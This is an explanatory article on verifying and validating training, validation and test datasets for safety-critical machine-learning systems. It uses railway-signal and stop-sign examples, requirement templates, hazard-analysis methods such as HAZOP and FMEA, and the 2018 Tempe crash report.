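# Data Validation for Machine-Learning Safety: Checking Requirements, Labels and Collection Conditions

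## Why machine-learning data need their own verification plan

In data verification, engineers compare a machine-learning system's dataset with a written list of requirements. In data validation, they check whether the list and the dataset suit the intended use, taking into account how the resulting system behaves. Both matter most where a failure could injure people, as in train control, driver assistance or medical diagnosis. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so an error in the data can cause an error in the behaviour that does not show in the code.

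### How a model gets its behaviour from examples

*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that reads railway signals from a camera on the train, a job drivers do today. The system uses supervised learning. Engineers collect samples, in this case photographs of signals, and attach to each one a label, the answer the system should give, such as "red" or "yellow". They build a model, a program with many adjustable values called parameters. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the model on the samples, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the parameters to bring the answers closer to the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what a red signal looks like in rain, so whether the finished model recognises one depends on the samples and labels used to train it.

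Engineers divide the samples into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose the settings that training doesn't change, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. They use the test set to evaluate the final version. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2021), a set of guidelines from French rail, aerospace and automotive engineers, recommends keeping the test set secret until that evaluation.

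In safety engineering, a hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a train running past a red signal. A requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must do, and a safety requirement is one that controls the risk from a hazard. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from the University of York for arguing that a learned component is safe. In its driving example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position. For the model, this means that the box it draws round a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. Engineers use conditions like this to derive data requirements, which state what a dataset must contain and how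 people must collect and label it. AMLAS groups these data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

Every such requirement presupposes an operating domain, the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. In the automotive and aviation literature, this is called the operational design domain (ODD). Cappi and colleagues want engineers to define it with named variables, such as time of day, brightness and weather, and to be able to trace the training and test data back to it.

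### Verification, validation and the validation set

The current specification for AI in cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), has separate clauses on dataset verification and dataset validation. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) reports the specification's definitions. Verification means confirming with objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements, and validation means confirming, also with objective evidence, that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use.

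Suppose a data requirement calls for at least 2,000 images taken at night. Counting them is verification, while discovering that the trains also run through tunnels, which no requirement mentions, is validation. A dataset can pass every verification check and still be unfit because a requirement is missing.

The word "validation" does not always carry this meaning, so anyone who audits a project needs to work out which sense is intended. In machine learning, the validation set is used to tune the model, and a team that has "validated" its model on that set has not shown that it is fit for use, as a safety engineer would require. In AMLAS, the activity "Validate ML Data" means checking the datasets against their data requirements, which ISO defines as verification. *Road vehicles* also uses the term "AI system safety validation", which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework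 for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) distinguishes from the broader use of "validation" in general safety engineering.

| Expression | Where it occurs | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set, development set | Machine learning generally; Abbaspour and colleagues | Data for choosing between versions of a model |
| Development data | Hawkins and colleagues | The training set and the validation set together |
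| Verification data | Hawkins and colleagues | A test set that the developers never see |
| Validate ML Data | Hawkins and colleagues | Data verification |
| Dataset validation | ISO | Data validation |

AMLAS also has a category called "internal test data". Developers do not train on these data but use them to pick the best of several candidate models, so they serve partly as a validation set, and only the verification data are a test set in the strict sense.

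### What the older data standards leave open

Safety-critical industries relied on data long before machine learning and have standards for such data. Picard and colleagues examined two of these standards. DO-200B covers aeronautical databases, such as the navigation data that a flight management system uses to guide an aircraft. It requires engineers to define data quality requirements (such as accuracy, resolution, timeliness and completeness), the procedures for processing the data, and the audits and reviews that check both. EN 50128, a standard for railway software, includes a section on the data that configure a general program for a particular installation. These data must be complete, correct and compatible with each other and with the program. For the two highest safety integrity levels, which include signalling, the standard highly recommends formal proof. Such proof is feasible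 because the data have a clear structure. For instance, engineers can state as a theorem that the graph of track areas is strongly connected, meaning that every area can be reached from every other, and have a tool check it.

Picard and colleagues think the general approach carries over to machine learning. Engineers still need to define quality, processing and quality management, and have procedures for verifying them. But they argue that this covers only part of the problem.

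In the older systems, the code describes everything the system could do, and the data select among those possibilities. Wrong data can still be dangerous, for example if they misplace a runway, but engineers can prove from the code alone that some properties hold whatever the data contain. They mostly can't do this with a trained model, because the code that runs a neural network looks much the same whether the network has learned to stop at red signals or to ignore them. The requirements on the data are also harder to derive. Engineers can work out how precisely an airport map must place a runway from the precision the aircraft's trajectory needs and the algorithm that computes the trajectory. There is no such calculation for a trained model, because the algorithm itself is learned from the data.

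Completeness changes most. For a navigation database it can mean "all runways and taxiways of all airports in France", which someone could check against a list. No such list exists for images of railway signals. Cappi and colleagues offer a partial table of the conditions that affect these images, each with a few coarse levels, such as three for fog, three for rain and five for type of location. Even without stray light sources and objects that block the view, the table gives about 4.7 million combinations. Some are impossible (a tunnel has no sun), but each possible one covers an unlimited number of different images. A dataset can only sample these images, so engineers must choose and defend a statistical criterion for completeness instead of checking that everything is there.

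The standards have changed since 2020, but not enough to make the argument obsolete. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European standard EN 50716, replaced EN 50128 and kept a clause on systems configured by application data. An April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716 acknowledges that training data probably represent the possible inputs incompletely, which makes it hard to show how much testing has covered. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 goes much further and sets out a life cycle for datasets, from requirements to maintenance. But ISO also states that applications differ too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. It concentrates instead on principles for an argument, and each project must still make that argument and write its own data requirements and checks.

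### Data as a specification

Picard and colleagues go further and treat the dataset as part of the system's specification, or as the whole specification where engineers can express the wanted behaviour only as input-output pairs. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, develop a similar idea by comparison with aircraft software. Aircraft software developers break high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, into low-level requirements, which tell a programmer how to do it, often in pseudo-code. Banks and Ashmore argue that in machine learning the training data take the place of the low-level requirements.

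Banks and Ashmore's fictional example is a drone that must detect its own landing on an unprepared strip, where the usual switch on the wheels would not work. The high-level requirement names the sensors and the four permitted answers: in the air, on approach, landing and landed. There are no written requirements below that level. If the drone touches down very smoothly on wet ground, stray reflections can make the laser altimeter read high while the accelerometers register almost nothing, so the readings resemble flight. Whether the network should answer "landing" then depends on the recorded landings and their labels. If the recordings include no such touchdown, or similar readings carry conflicting labels, the specification has a gap that a reviewer who reads only the documents will miss. The team cannot simply write down the missing rules. Banks and Ashmore remark that if it could detail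 the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related function.

Banks and Ashmore start from the seven criteria that aviation applies to low-level requirements and derive nine areas in which confidence in training data is needed, including sufficiency, self-consistency and freedom from bias. They call these nine areas a bare minimum. Their short position paper establishes only that each aviation criterion has a counterpart for training data.

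A specification made of examples can also contain patterns that nobody intended. Cappi and colleagues show a set of pet images in which every cat is indoors beside a food bowl and every dog is outside against a green background. The concepts "cat" and "animal with a bowl" fit these images equally well, so a model trained on them may learn either.

Training data are only partly comparable to a specification, because the learning algorithm and the structure of the network also shape the resulting model. Hawkins and colleagues describe a project that produces five acceptable models, each better than the others on one class of object. They claim only that good data make it possible to build a model that meets its safety requirements. Testing is still needed to determine whether a particular model meets them.

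### How a good test score can hide bad data

Even if a model does well on samples it has never seen, the data still need to be audited. The test set usually comes from the same source as the rest of the data, so it can have the same faults.

In a hypothetical case, a railway company photographs signals from April to September, between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., taking one image for each approach to a signal. It collects 100,000 images and assigns 80,000 to training, 10,000 to validation and 10,000 to testing. The sun is never low behind a signal at those times, but in year-round service it is on 4 per cent of approaches. The trained model misreads 0.5 per cent of signals in the conditions the images cover and 30 per cent of signals with a low sun behind them.

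On the test set the model makes 50 errors in 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. The company may even put a margin on this figure with a bound that Cappi and colleagues recommend. If *n* is the number of test samples, *p̂* the error rate on them and *δ* the accepted chance of being wrong, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true error rate *p* satisfies

$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{p}}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

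For *δ* = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.73 per cent. In service, however, 10,000 approaches consist of 9,600 ordinary ones, with 48 errors, and 400 with a low sun, with 120 errors. The total is 168 errors, or 1.68 per cent, more than twice the supposed upper limit. The formula is valid for independent samples from the target distribution, but the company sampled summer middays. A million more images from the same campaign would only tighten the bound on the error rate for summer middays.

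A labelling fault can go undetected in the same way. Suppose that the company's images cover the whole year, but that a distant red lamp looks orange in 2 per cent of them, and the instructions tell annotators to mark orange lamps as yellow, which to a driver means caution instead of stop. The test set contains 200 such images. The model learns to classify them all as yellow and is scored as correct each time. If it makes 50 errors elsewhere, it is wrong 250 times, but the report shows only 50 errors. A better model that classified the 200 lamps as red and made the same 50 errors elsewhere would appear to fail five times as often. If the validation set had the same fault, the developers would reject the better model in favour of the one that runs red signals.

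Re-checking labels after training may not help either. Cappi and colleagues describe a common practice of inspecting labels only where the model performed worst, on the assumption that most labels are right. Here the model and the labels agree, so the inspector sees none of the 200 images.

Both faults are easy to find by inspecting the data before training a model. Counting the images by the position of the sun would show that some positions have none (Picard and colleagues include an automatic check of the sun's elevation). An expert who relabelled a random sample of the red signals would soon find the orange ones among them. A separately collected test set could also expose both faults, but only if the second team worked differently. A team that went out in the same summer with the same instructions would repeat both mistakes. Each of these checks depends on a written statement of what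 the data should contain and how people should label them.

### What each of the three sets needs

That statement cannot be identical for all three sets, because they serve different purposes. A training set should cover the operating domain as fully as possible, but it need not match the proportions found in service. Cappi and colleagues allow developers to over-represent situations that are difficult, critical or especially instructive, such as take-off and landing for an aircraft. The railway company could give low-sun images a quarter of its training set if that helped the model. (Picard and colleagues quote a stricter wording, under which classes appear in their operational proportions and developers justify every departure. The looser rule fits how people actually train models, though a record of the reasons is still useful.)

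Developers use the validation set to choose which version of the model to keep, so Abbaspour and colleagues ask that it be distinct from the training set and representative enough of real driving. The test set has the strictest requirements on proportions. For its score to estimate performance in service, conditions must occur in it about as often as they do in service. For the railway company, that means about 400 low-sun images in 10,000.

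A proportionally sampled test set of 10,000 images will include about one image of a dangerous condition that arises on one approach in 10,000, and one image is very little evidence. Cappi and colleagues therefore add separate tests for difficult cases. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data to concentrate on challenging conditions within the operating domain, such as a car using high beams in fog on a wet, icy road while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. A plan can include both proportional samples and difficult cases as long as their results are reported separately, because an average over the two would not estimate the error rate in service or in an emergency.

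The difficult cases also need to be kept secret. Developers who know that a particular image defeats their model can add it to the training set and produce a version that handles that image correctly but is still weak on similar ones. Hawkins and colleagues hide the verification data from developers for this reason.

### Three documents and three experts

Picard and colleagues divide the written work among three documents. The Dataset Definition Standard contains recommendations for any machine-learning project, such as rules for splitting data. Its first version has around 50. The Dataset Requirement Specification lists the data requirements for one system. Some come from the system's own requirements and others from applying the general standard to that system. The Dataset Verification Plan gives a procedure for each requirement, written as program code or pseudo-code for checks a computer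 can do and as a sequence of actions for checks a person must do.

Three kinds of expert write them together. The application expert knows the operation, its conditions and the consequences of a mistake, and is responsible above all for making the data representative. The acquisition expert knows the sensors, what disturbs them and how steps such as compression affect the data. Picard and colleagues call it bad practice to take an off-the-shelf dataset or camera, and consider this role necessary partly because teams so often do so. The machine-learning expert is responsible for the size of the dataset, the coherence of the labels and the separation of training from test data.

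The verification plan has to come before the dataset, because its checks may need metadata, recorded facts about each sample that the model never uses. For example, a program needs the time and place a photograph was taken to compute the height of the sun in it. If the railway company had saved its photographs without time and position, it could not have checked the right requirement even if it had written it afterwards.

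## Deriving data requirements and reviewing them

Every data requirement for a safety-critical system should be traceable to a hazard. Engineers first ask what accident they have to prevent, then what the system must do to prevent it and how well the model must perform its part. They need these answers before they can specify the data for training the model and testing whether it performs well enough. Each step rests on assumptions, so a reviewer needs to see every step and its assumptions as well as the final list of requirements.

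### From a missed stop sign to a performance target

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, goes through these steps for a car that has to recognise stop signs. (He is also the first author of AMLAS. The British Standards Institution, BSI, published the example.)

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and fails to stop. Safety engineers start with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The camera supplies many frames, so the car has many chances to detect each sign. The engineers therefore account for the frame rate, the rule for combining detections, the car's top speed and its worst-case braking. They then require the learned component to detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the right place, in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections,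 because a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision. A third allows an error of at most 1.2 metres in the sign's position, because a car on the motorway should not stop for a sign meant for an exit lane.

These requirements need a review before anyone considers data. The original limit applied to missed signs, but the derived one applies to frames. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a component that finds 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never finds the twentieth, perhaps because ivy covers half of it, succeeds in 95 per cent of those frames. The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that it must report nothing in over 99 per cent of such frames, or that it must avoid only false detections made with more than 99 per cent confidence.

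Next, the engineers restate the requirements in terms that suit the model, which draws boxes on an image and knows nothing of metres. Hawkins uses mean average precision. This score, between 0 and 1, combines how many of the real signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes overlap the correct ones. The model must score at least 0.90. Someone then has to show that this threshold secures the three earlier requirements, for instance that a box with enough overlap also puts the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. (Hawkins words this check the other way round, from a failed overlap to a failed distance. That would not catch a box that passes on overlap and still misplaces the sign.)

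The model must keep this score under varying conditions. Hawkins lists six features, each with a few levels: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obscuration and sign damage. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends that safety requirements in general combine a performance target with its operating conditions, and it includes camera degradation among those conditions. Hawkins's list omits dirty or failing cameras. His design leaves that problem to an earlier processing step, which may reject such images.

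### Four properties and nine

The data requirements follow from the performance target and its conditions. AMLAS groups them under four properties, and Hawkins and colleagues give examples of each.

Relevance is the extent to which the data match the intended operating domain. A diagnostic system for British hospitals needs X-ray images representative of the machines those hospitals use, because other machines process images differently and leave different artefacts.

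Completeness is the extent to which the data cover measurable dimensions of the operating domain. For a model that predicts how long patients with liver failure will live, an example requirement is that the data include patients with bilirubin levels across the range 5.13 to 32.49, with no unit given. If the unit is micromoles per litre, this is roughly the normal range for healthy adults, and people with liver failure often have several times as much. A dataset could therefore meet the requirement yet include hardly any patients with high bilirubin, who matter most for this model.

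Accuracy concerns whether the recorded values and labels are right. If the system must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, annotators need to know which point of a pedestrian counts as the position. In the example, it is the extremity closest to the roadway.

Balance concerns how samples are distributed. DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney failure was trained on data in which 93.6 per cent of patients were male, although hospitals would use the model for both sexes.

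The stop-sign example uses the same four headings. For relevance, the images must represent what the car's camera would produce and show only signs found on UK roads. For accuracy, each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. For balance, every sign in the British regulations must have the same number of samples. For completeness, the samples must represent each viable combination of the six features. The dataset in Hawkins's example has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign.

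The team finds several gaps in its checks. It removes German signs that do not apply in Britain, discards some of the plentiful speed-limit signs, and merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones and inspects a random sample of those from a generative model.

If the requirements are taken literally, more gaps remain. Deleting German signs does not supply British signs that Germany lacks. The merged wildlife class has the right size, but each wildlife sign no longer has its own quota. The largest gap is in completeness. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other three features have three, which gives

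$$4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations. For 43 classes that makes 74,304, more than the number of images. Some combinations cannot occur, but the specification would have to list the viable ones before anyone could check them. Counting the images with heavy rain tests only one feature at a time. Hawkins calls his list of features simplified, and a real project would have a longer one.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties instead of four. The table paraphrases the working definitions from Abbaspour and colleagues and gives a hypothetical fault for each property in a set of railway-signal images.

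| Property | Working meaning | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels follow a written specification, with quality checks or a measured error rate | Boxes cut off half the lamp |
| Completeness | Data and metadata reach explicit coverage targets | No images from tunnels |
| Correctness | Data correspond to the real thing | The camera turns red lamps orange |
| Independence | No information leaks between datasets | Frames from one approach are in both the training and test sets |
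| Integrity | Controls prevent corruption and processing errors | A script swaps the red and blue colour channels |
| Representativeness | The distribution of the data suits the operating domain | Nearly all test images come from suburban lines, but most trains run in the country |
| Temporality | The team takes account of ageing and change | The images predate a switch from filament bulbs to LEDs |
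| Traceability | Others can reconstruct where the data came from and how the team used them | Nobody knows which camera took one batch |
| Verifiability | An objective procedure can settle whether the data comply | "Good visibility" has no measurable definition |

The four AMLAS properties mainly describe what is in a dataset. The longer list adds the relation between datasets (independence), what happens to data after collection (integrity and temporality) and whether an outsider can check any of it (traceability and verifiability). AMLAS covers part of this elsewhere, for example with a log of how the data was generated, but a team that works only from the four properties can easily leave something out. For example, none of the five data requirements in the stop-sign example forbids near-identical frames of the same sign from appearing in both the training and the internal test images.

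The longer list has no separate entry for balance, which can conflict with representativeness. Training and test sets need different proportions, so whoever writes a requirement has to specify which set it applies to.

A team that starts from a public dataset will probably have to supply some of the nine properties itself. Abbaspour and colleagues looked for documented evidence of them in three well-known driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. In all three, they found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. They found partial evidence of independence in KITTI and none in the other two.

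### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A list of properties doesn't tell engineers which features of the world should vary in the data. Picard and colleagues start from the explicit need for their railway-signal reader to work day and night. They translate this into a measurable feature, a light level between two limits X and Y. (They give the limits in lumens, but light falling on a surface is measured in lux.) They note that the need could also mean a range of sun elevations. The two readings lead to different datasets. In a tunnel at noon, the sun is high but the light level is low, so a dataset that covers every sun elevation may contain no dark daytime images.

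This mismatch is common. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the operating-domain limits that system engineers define do not always match the limits that matter in the data. For example, "night" describes a condition of the railway, but the model receives only pixels, whose values also depend on street lamps and the camera's exposure time.

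Most relevant features are not in the system's requirements. Some come from experience. Train drivers know that speed and changes of contrast make signals harder to read, so Picard and colleagues include both, even though they may matter less to a model. But a model may also be sensitive to things a driver would never notice, such as temperature. To find these, Picard and colleagues follow the optical path from the lamp to the sensor and ask what could change the image at each element along the way.

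The system's only input is an image, so the environment can affect its answer only through that image. Rain between the lamp and the lens can alter the image. So can the mechanical links between the camera and the signal: the camera is fixed to the train, the train stands on the track, and both the track and the signal stand on the ground. The train's vibration blurs the image, and on a curve the banked track makes the train lean, so the signal appears tilted. A requirement to cover "day and night" doesn't mention banked track, but a model trained only on upright signals may fail there. The analysis also has to include the electronics that turn light into a stored file, because compression or automatic exposure can change the colour of a small bright lamp.

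Picard and colleagues then judge the dataset by three criteria that engineers also apply to ordinary requirements. The dataset is valid if every input-output pair agrees with the specification, and they want this confirmed before a pair is used for training. Pairs that look right individually can still contradict each other, so Cappi and colleagues also ask engineers to state consistency rules and check them across the whole dataset. For example, a rule could require a signal to have the same identity and position in every image that shows it.

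The dataset is complete if it represents all foreseeable conditions of the system's working life. The optical-path analysis serves this criterion.

The third criterion, innocuity, means that the dataset specifies nothing beyond the intended function, or that the team can show that any extra function is harmless. The pet images in which every cat is beside a food bowl fail this criterion. A reviewer can look for such patterns by comparing the labels with metadata such as place, camera and month, and investigating any label that nearly always occurs with one value. This check finds only patterns recorded in the metadata, so it would miss a smear on the lens that was present whenever the signal was red. Innocuity is therefore the hardest of the three criteria to establish.

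### Can engineers know the relevant features in advance?

Picard and colleagues themselves raise an objection to this approach. Whether a feature is relevant depends on its effect on the learning algorithm, and the team may not have chosen an algorithm when it writes the specification. Thermal noise, for example, might seriously degrade one model but not affect another. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, similarly warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may fit machine learning poorly because machine learning is driven by data.

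Picard and colleagues reply that it may be wise to refine the specification alongside the model. Experts anticipate what they can, then make corrections based on later results. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe how this works in AMLAS. When verification reveals conditions in which the model violates a safety requirement, engineers analyse them, revise the robustness requirements if necessary and gather more data. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) makes failures central to the whole process. Its framework, REAL, links the requirements for data, model and system, and uses failures to explore alternatives to them. The paper demonstrates the framework with an example from autonomous driving.

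I find no way round one limit of this reply: it works only for features that vary in the test data.

If the test data include no images from banked track, testing cannot reveal the model's failures there before it enters service. The optical-path analysis is therefore still necessary, because it identifies conditions to include in the test data before anyone knows whether they matter. It also shows what to record with each image. If the train saves its speed, position and camera temperature every time, the team can study those features later without a new collection campaign.

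Refinement also has drawbacks. Each time developers study a model's failures on hidden test images, the next version must be tested on new images. A team under pressure can also use refinement to delete a condition that its model cannot handle from the specification. This is legitimate only if the system stops relying on the model in that condition, for instance because the driver takes over in dense fog. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any case where the model meets its safety requirements for only part of the input space, so that the engineers of the surrounding system can respond.

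### Three questions for a reviewer

Reviewers usually check whether each requirement is unambiguous, singular, consistent, feasible and verifiable, and Abbaspour and colleagues recommend such a review for data requirements. But a requirement can meet all these criteria and still be far too weak. The examples that Abbaspour and colleagues give are meant to show test methods, not to form a full specification, but they can also be used to illustrate three further questions.

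A review should check whether the specification determines what the dataset contains. One example requires the dataset to include annotated pedestrians whose occlusion (the share of the body that something hides) does not exceed 70 per cent. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible meets this requirement. A repaired version could read: "The training set shall contain at least 500 pedestrians in each of three occlusion bands: up to 10 per cent, over 10 and up to 40 per cent, and over 40 and up to 70 per cent." The number 500 is illustrative and would need its own justification.

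Reviewers should also check whether a requirement specifies the collection conditions. Another example requires at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test set, which a single drive could supply in about 73 seconds at 30 frames per second. The corrected requirement must specify how the frames are collected: "The test set shall contain at least 2,200 frames from the production camera at its production mounting height, with at most two frames from any one drive, on routes and at times drawn at random from the planned service." The team would then need at least 1,100 drives. In a real specification, each part of the quoted sentence would be a separate requirement with its own check.

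Reviewers should check whether a data requirement specifies the scenarios to be covered. For example, the makers of an emergency braking system might write, "The dataset shall contain pedestrians crossing the road at marked crossings by day and by night." This specifies the content and lighting but covers only pedestrians at marked crossings. A better version adds people who cross elsewhere, step out from between parked cars or push a bicycle, and sets a minimum number of separate encounters for each case in daylight and in darkness.

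An accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how such an assumption can enter a design. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software predicted each road user's path partly from a goal typical of that user's class. For example, it expected a vehicle to generally follow its lane, but it assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict from a pedestrian's movement that she would cross, though only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

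In this crash the software never did so. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions. Fortune (2019) quoted a statement from the investigation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report is more exact, since the software had some ability to predict a crossing.

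People at the company knew that pedestrians cross in such places. The company's training for the cars' human operators covered jaywalking, operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The investigators gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. None of their findings concerns training data, so the case is not evidence that a better dataset would have prevented the death. It is useful to reviewers because the company's own operator training contradicted an assumption in the design. Reviewers can find the same kind of contradiction by comparing the scenarios in a data specification with training manuals, incident reports and recordings from the road.

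### Hazard analysis of a requirement

Hazard analysis is more systematic than the three questions, which depend on what a reviewer happens to think of. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team from several disciplines combines each parameter of a design with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong", and asks what each deviation would cause. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that HAZOP is based on the idea that risks arise from deviations from what the designers intended. The method comes from the chemical industry, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts it to machine learning with further guidewords, including "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label.

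The table applies five guidewords to a requirement for the railway system: "The training set shall contain at least 2,000 images of signals at night."

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No night image shows a red signal | The camera train had a clear route every night | A minimum number for each signal state |
| Less | The 2,000 images show only 40 signals | The camera saved 50 frames on each approach | A minimum number of signals and a maximum number of frames per approach |
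| Wrong | Some "night" images show daylight | The camera's clock was in the wrong time zone | A check of the recorded time against the brightness of the image |
| Perturbed | Some files differ from the originals | An intruder replaced them on the server | A digital fingerprint of every file at collection |
| Incapable | Annotators cannot tell the colour of some lamps | Long exposure turned the lamps white | A rule for marking and counting these images instead of dropping them |

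A dataset with any of the five deviations could still contain 2,000 images, so a program that only counted images would have passed it. The method takes a lot of work. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that considering too many deviations or going into too much detail leads to a combinatorial explosion, and that the results depend heavily on the analysts' ability. With 50 requirements, four parameters in each and five guidewords, a team would face 1,000 questions, so it makes sense to start with the requirements that trace to the worst hazards.

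Abbaspour and colleagues compare HAZOP with three other methods. One is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards, joining causes with logical operators such as AND and OR. For a train that passes a red signal, one branch might require both that the model misreads the signal and that a redundant channel fails to correct it. The team might then list missing low-sun images and wrong labels as possible causes of the misreading. The tree shows which data faults can cause an accident on their own and which need a second failure. The team can also add probabilities, but will rarely know how likely a missing condition is to cause an error. The method needs a known hazard to start from, and the tree becomes unwieldy when there are many data scenarios.

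Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction. The team takes each part of the dataset, or each step of its production, asks how it could fail and traces the effects. For example, the team might ask what happens if an annotator skips a frame or a conversion program rounds the coordinates. FMEA produces a detailed, prioritised list of faults, which suits labelling and processing. It takes a lot of effort and can miss accidents caused by a combination of minor faults.

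System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe control actions and the interactions that lead to them. Suppose the train saves images only when the model is unsure, and the company retrains the model on those images. Mistakes the model makes with confidence never enter the dataset, even though every step works as intended. STPA can find such problems, but it requires expertise and generates many scenarios that are hard to rank.

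Abbaspour and colleagues recommend HAZOP and STPA for finding broad problems early, and fault trees and FMEA for more detailed work on the design and production of the dataset. They compare the methods qualitatively, without counting the dataset faults each one finds, so their comparison is more useful for learning what a method looks for than for judging how well it performs.

### Recording a requirement and the reasons for it

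Each requirement that survives the review needs a record. Dey and Lee devised a template for this, which Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, reproduce. (Peng and colleagues argue that annotation needs a more specific template of its own.) Here is a hypothetical entry for banked track:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type (collection, representativeness, preparation or annotation) | Representativeness |
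| Identifier | DR-17 |
| Description | The training set shall include signals seen from track with a bank angle above 3 degrees |
| Evidence | A histogram of bank angles, from the train's position and the track survey |
| Acceptance criteria | At least 1,500 images above 3 degrees, from at least 300 signals |
| Horizontal trace (related items among the data requirements) | DR-4, which requires a position for every image |
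| Vertical trace (related items among the system's goals and risks) | The hazard "train passes a red signal" and the safety requirement for curves |

The description alone would allow a single image. Filling in the evidence and acceptance criteria makes the author decide what counts as success and shows that the check needs a track survey. A reviewer can follow the vertical trace in both directions. A hazard that no data requirement traces back to may indicate a gap, and a requirement with no link upwards may be unnecessary. The exception is a requirement that comes from the general Dataset Definition Standard, such as the rule against near-identical images in the training and test sets. Its entry can cite that rule instead of linking upwards.

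The template justifies requirements one at a time, so a specification can omit a necessary requirement even if every entry is sound. AMLAS therefore requires a data requirements justification report for the whole set, in which the team must argue that the data requirements are sufficient for developing a model that meets its safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues expect the argument to draw on expert review and statistical analysis, and they want assumptions about the operating environment stated explicitly. For the railway system, the team would have to justify the threshold of 3 degrees in the report, perhaps with a pilot model's error rate at different bank angles.

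The report is also the natural place to list features the experts considered but left out, and why. Picard and colleagues mention the phase of the moon as something a specification would probably not consider. If the report records that the experts dismissed it because signal lamps are far brighter than moonlight, a later reviewer can test that reason against night images. Without that record, the reviewer can't tell whether anyone thought of the moon.

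## Writing a check for every requirement

A criterion such as "at least 1,500 images above 3 degrees" leaves open who counts the images, from which records and with what margin. The verification plan settles this for each data requirement. Besides the procedure itself, Picard and colleagues want the plan to state how a program goes through the dataset and what error is permitted. For a check that needs a person, they want the sampling method, the decision criteria, the tools, and the inspectors' skills and background. Here are two hypothetical entries for the railway system:

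| | Height of the sun | Colour of the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A program computes the sun's elevation for every image and counts the images in each band | An inspector names the colour in a random sample of images without seeing the recorded label |
| Data needed | Time and position of each image | Full-resolution images and the signalling log |
| Tolerance | Up to 10 per cent fewer images than specified in a band | None |
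| Pass criterion | Every band has enough images | No wrong label in 300 images, each from a different approach |
| Skills | Able to run the program and read its error messages | Knows the signals and has normal colour vision |

Picard and colleagues prefer automatic checks where they are possible. A program can go through the whole dataset, costs less and isn't affected by fatigue. The team can also rerun it on every version, which matters because ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), a guide from the European body for space standards, advises repeating the quality assessment each time the dataset changes. But a mistake in the program affects every image, so the team needs to test the program too.

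### Records that nobody can add later

ECSS considers the type, amount and completeness of metadata to be as important for judging quality as the data themselves, and the plan has to specify them before collection starts.

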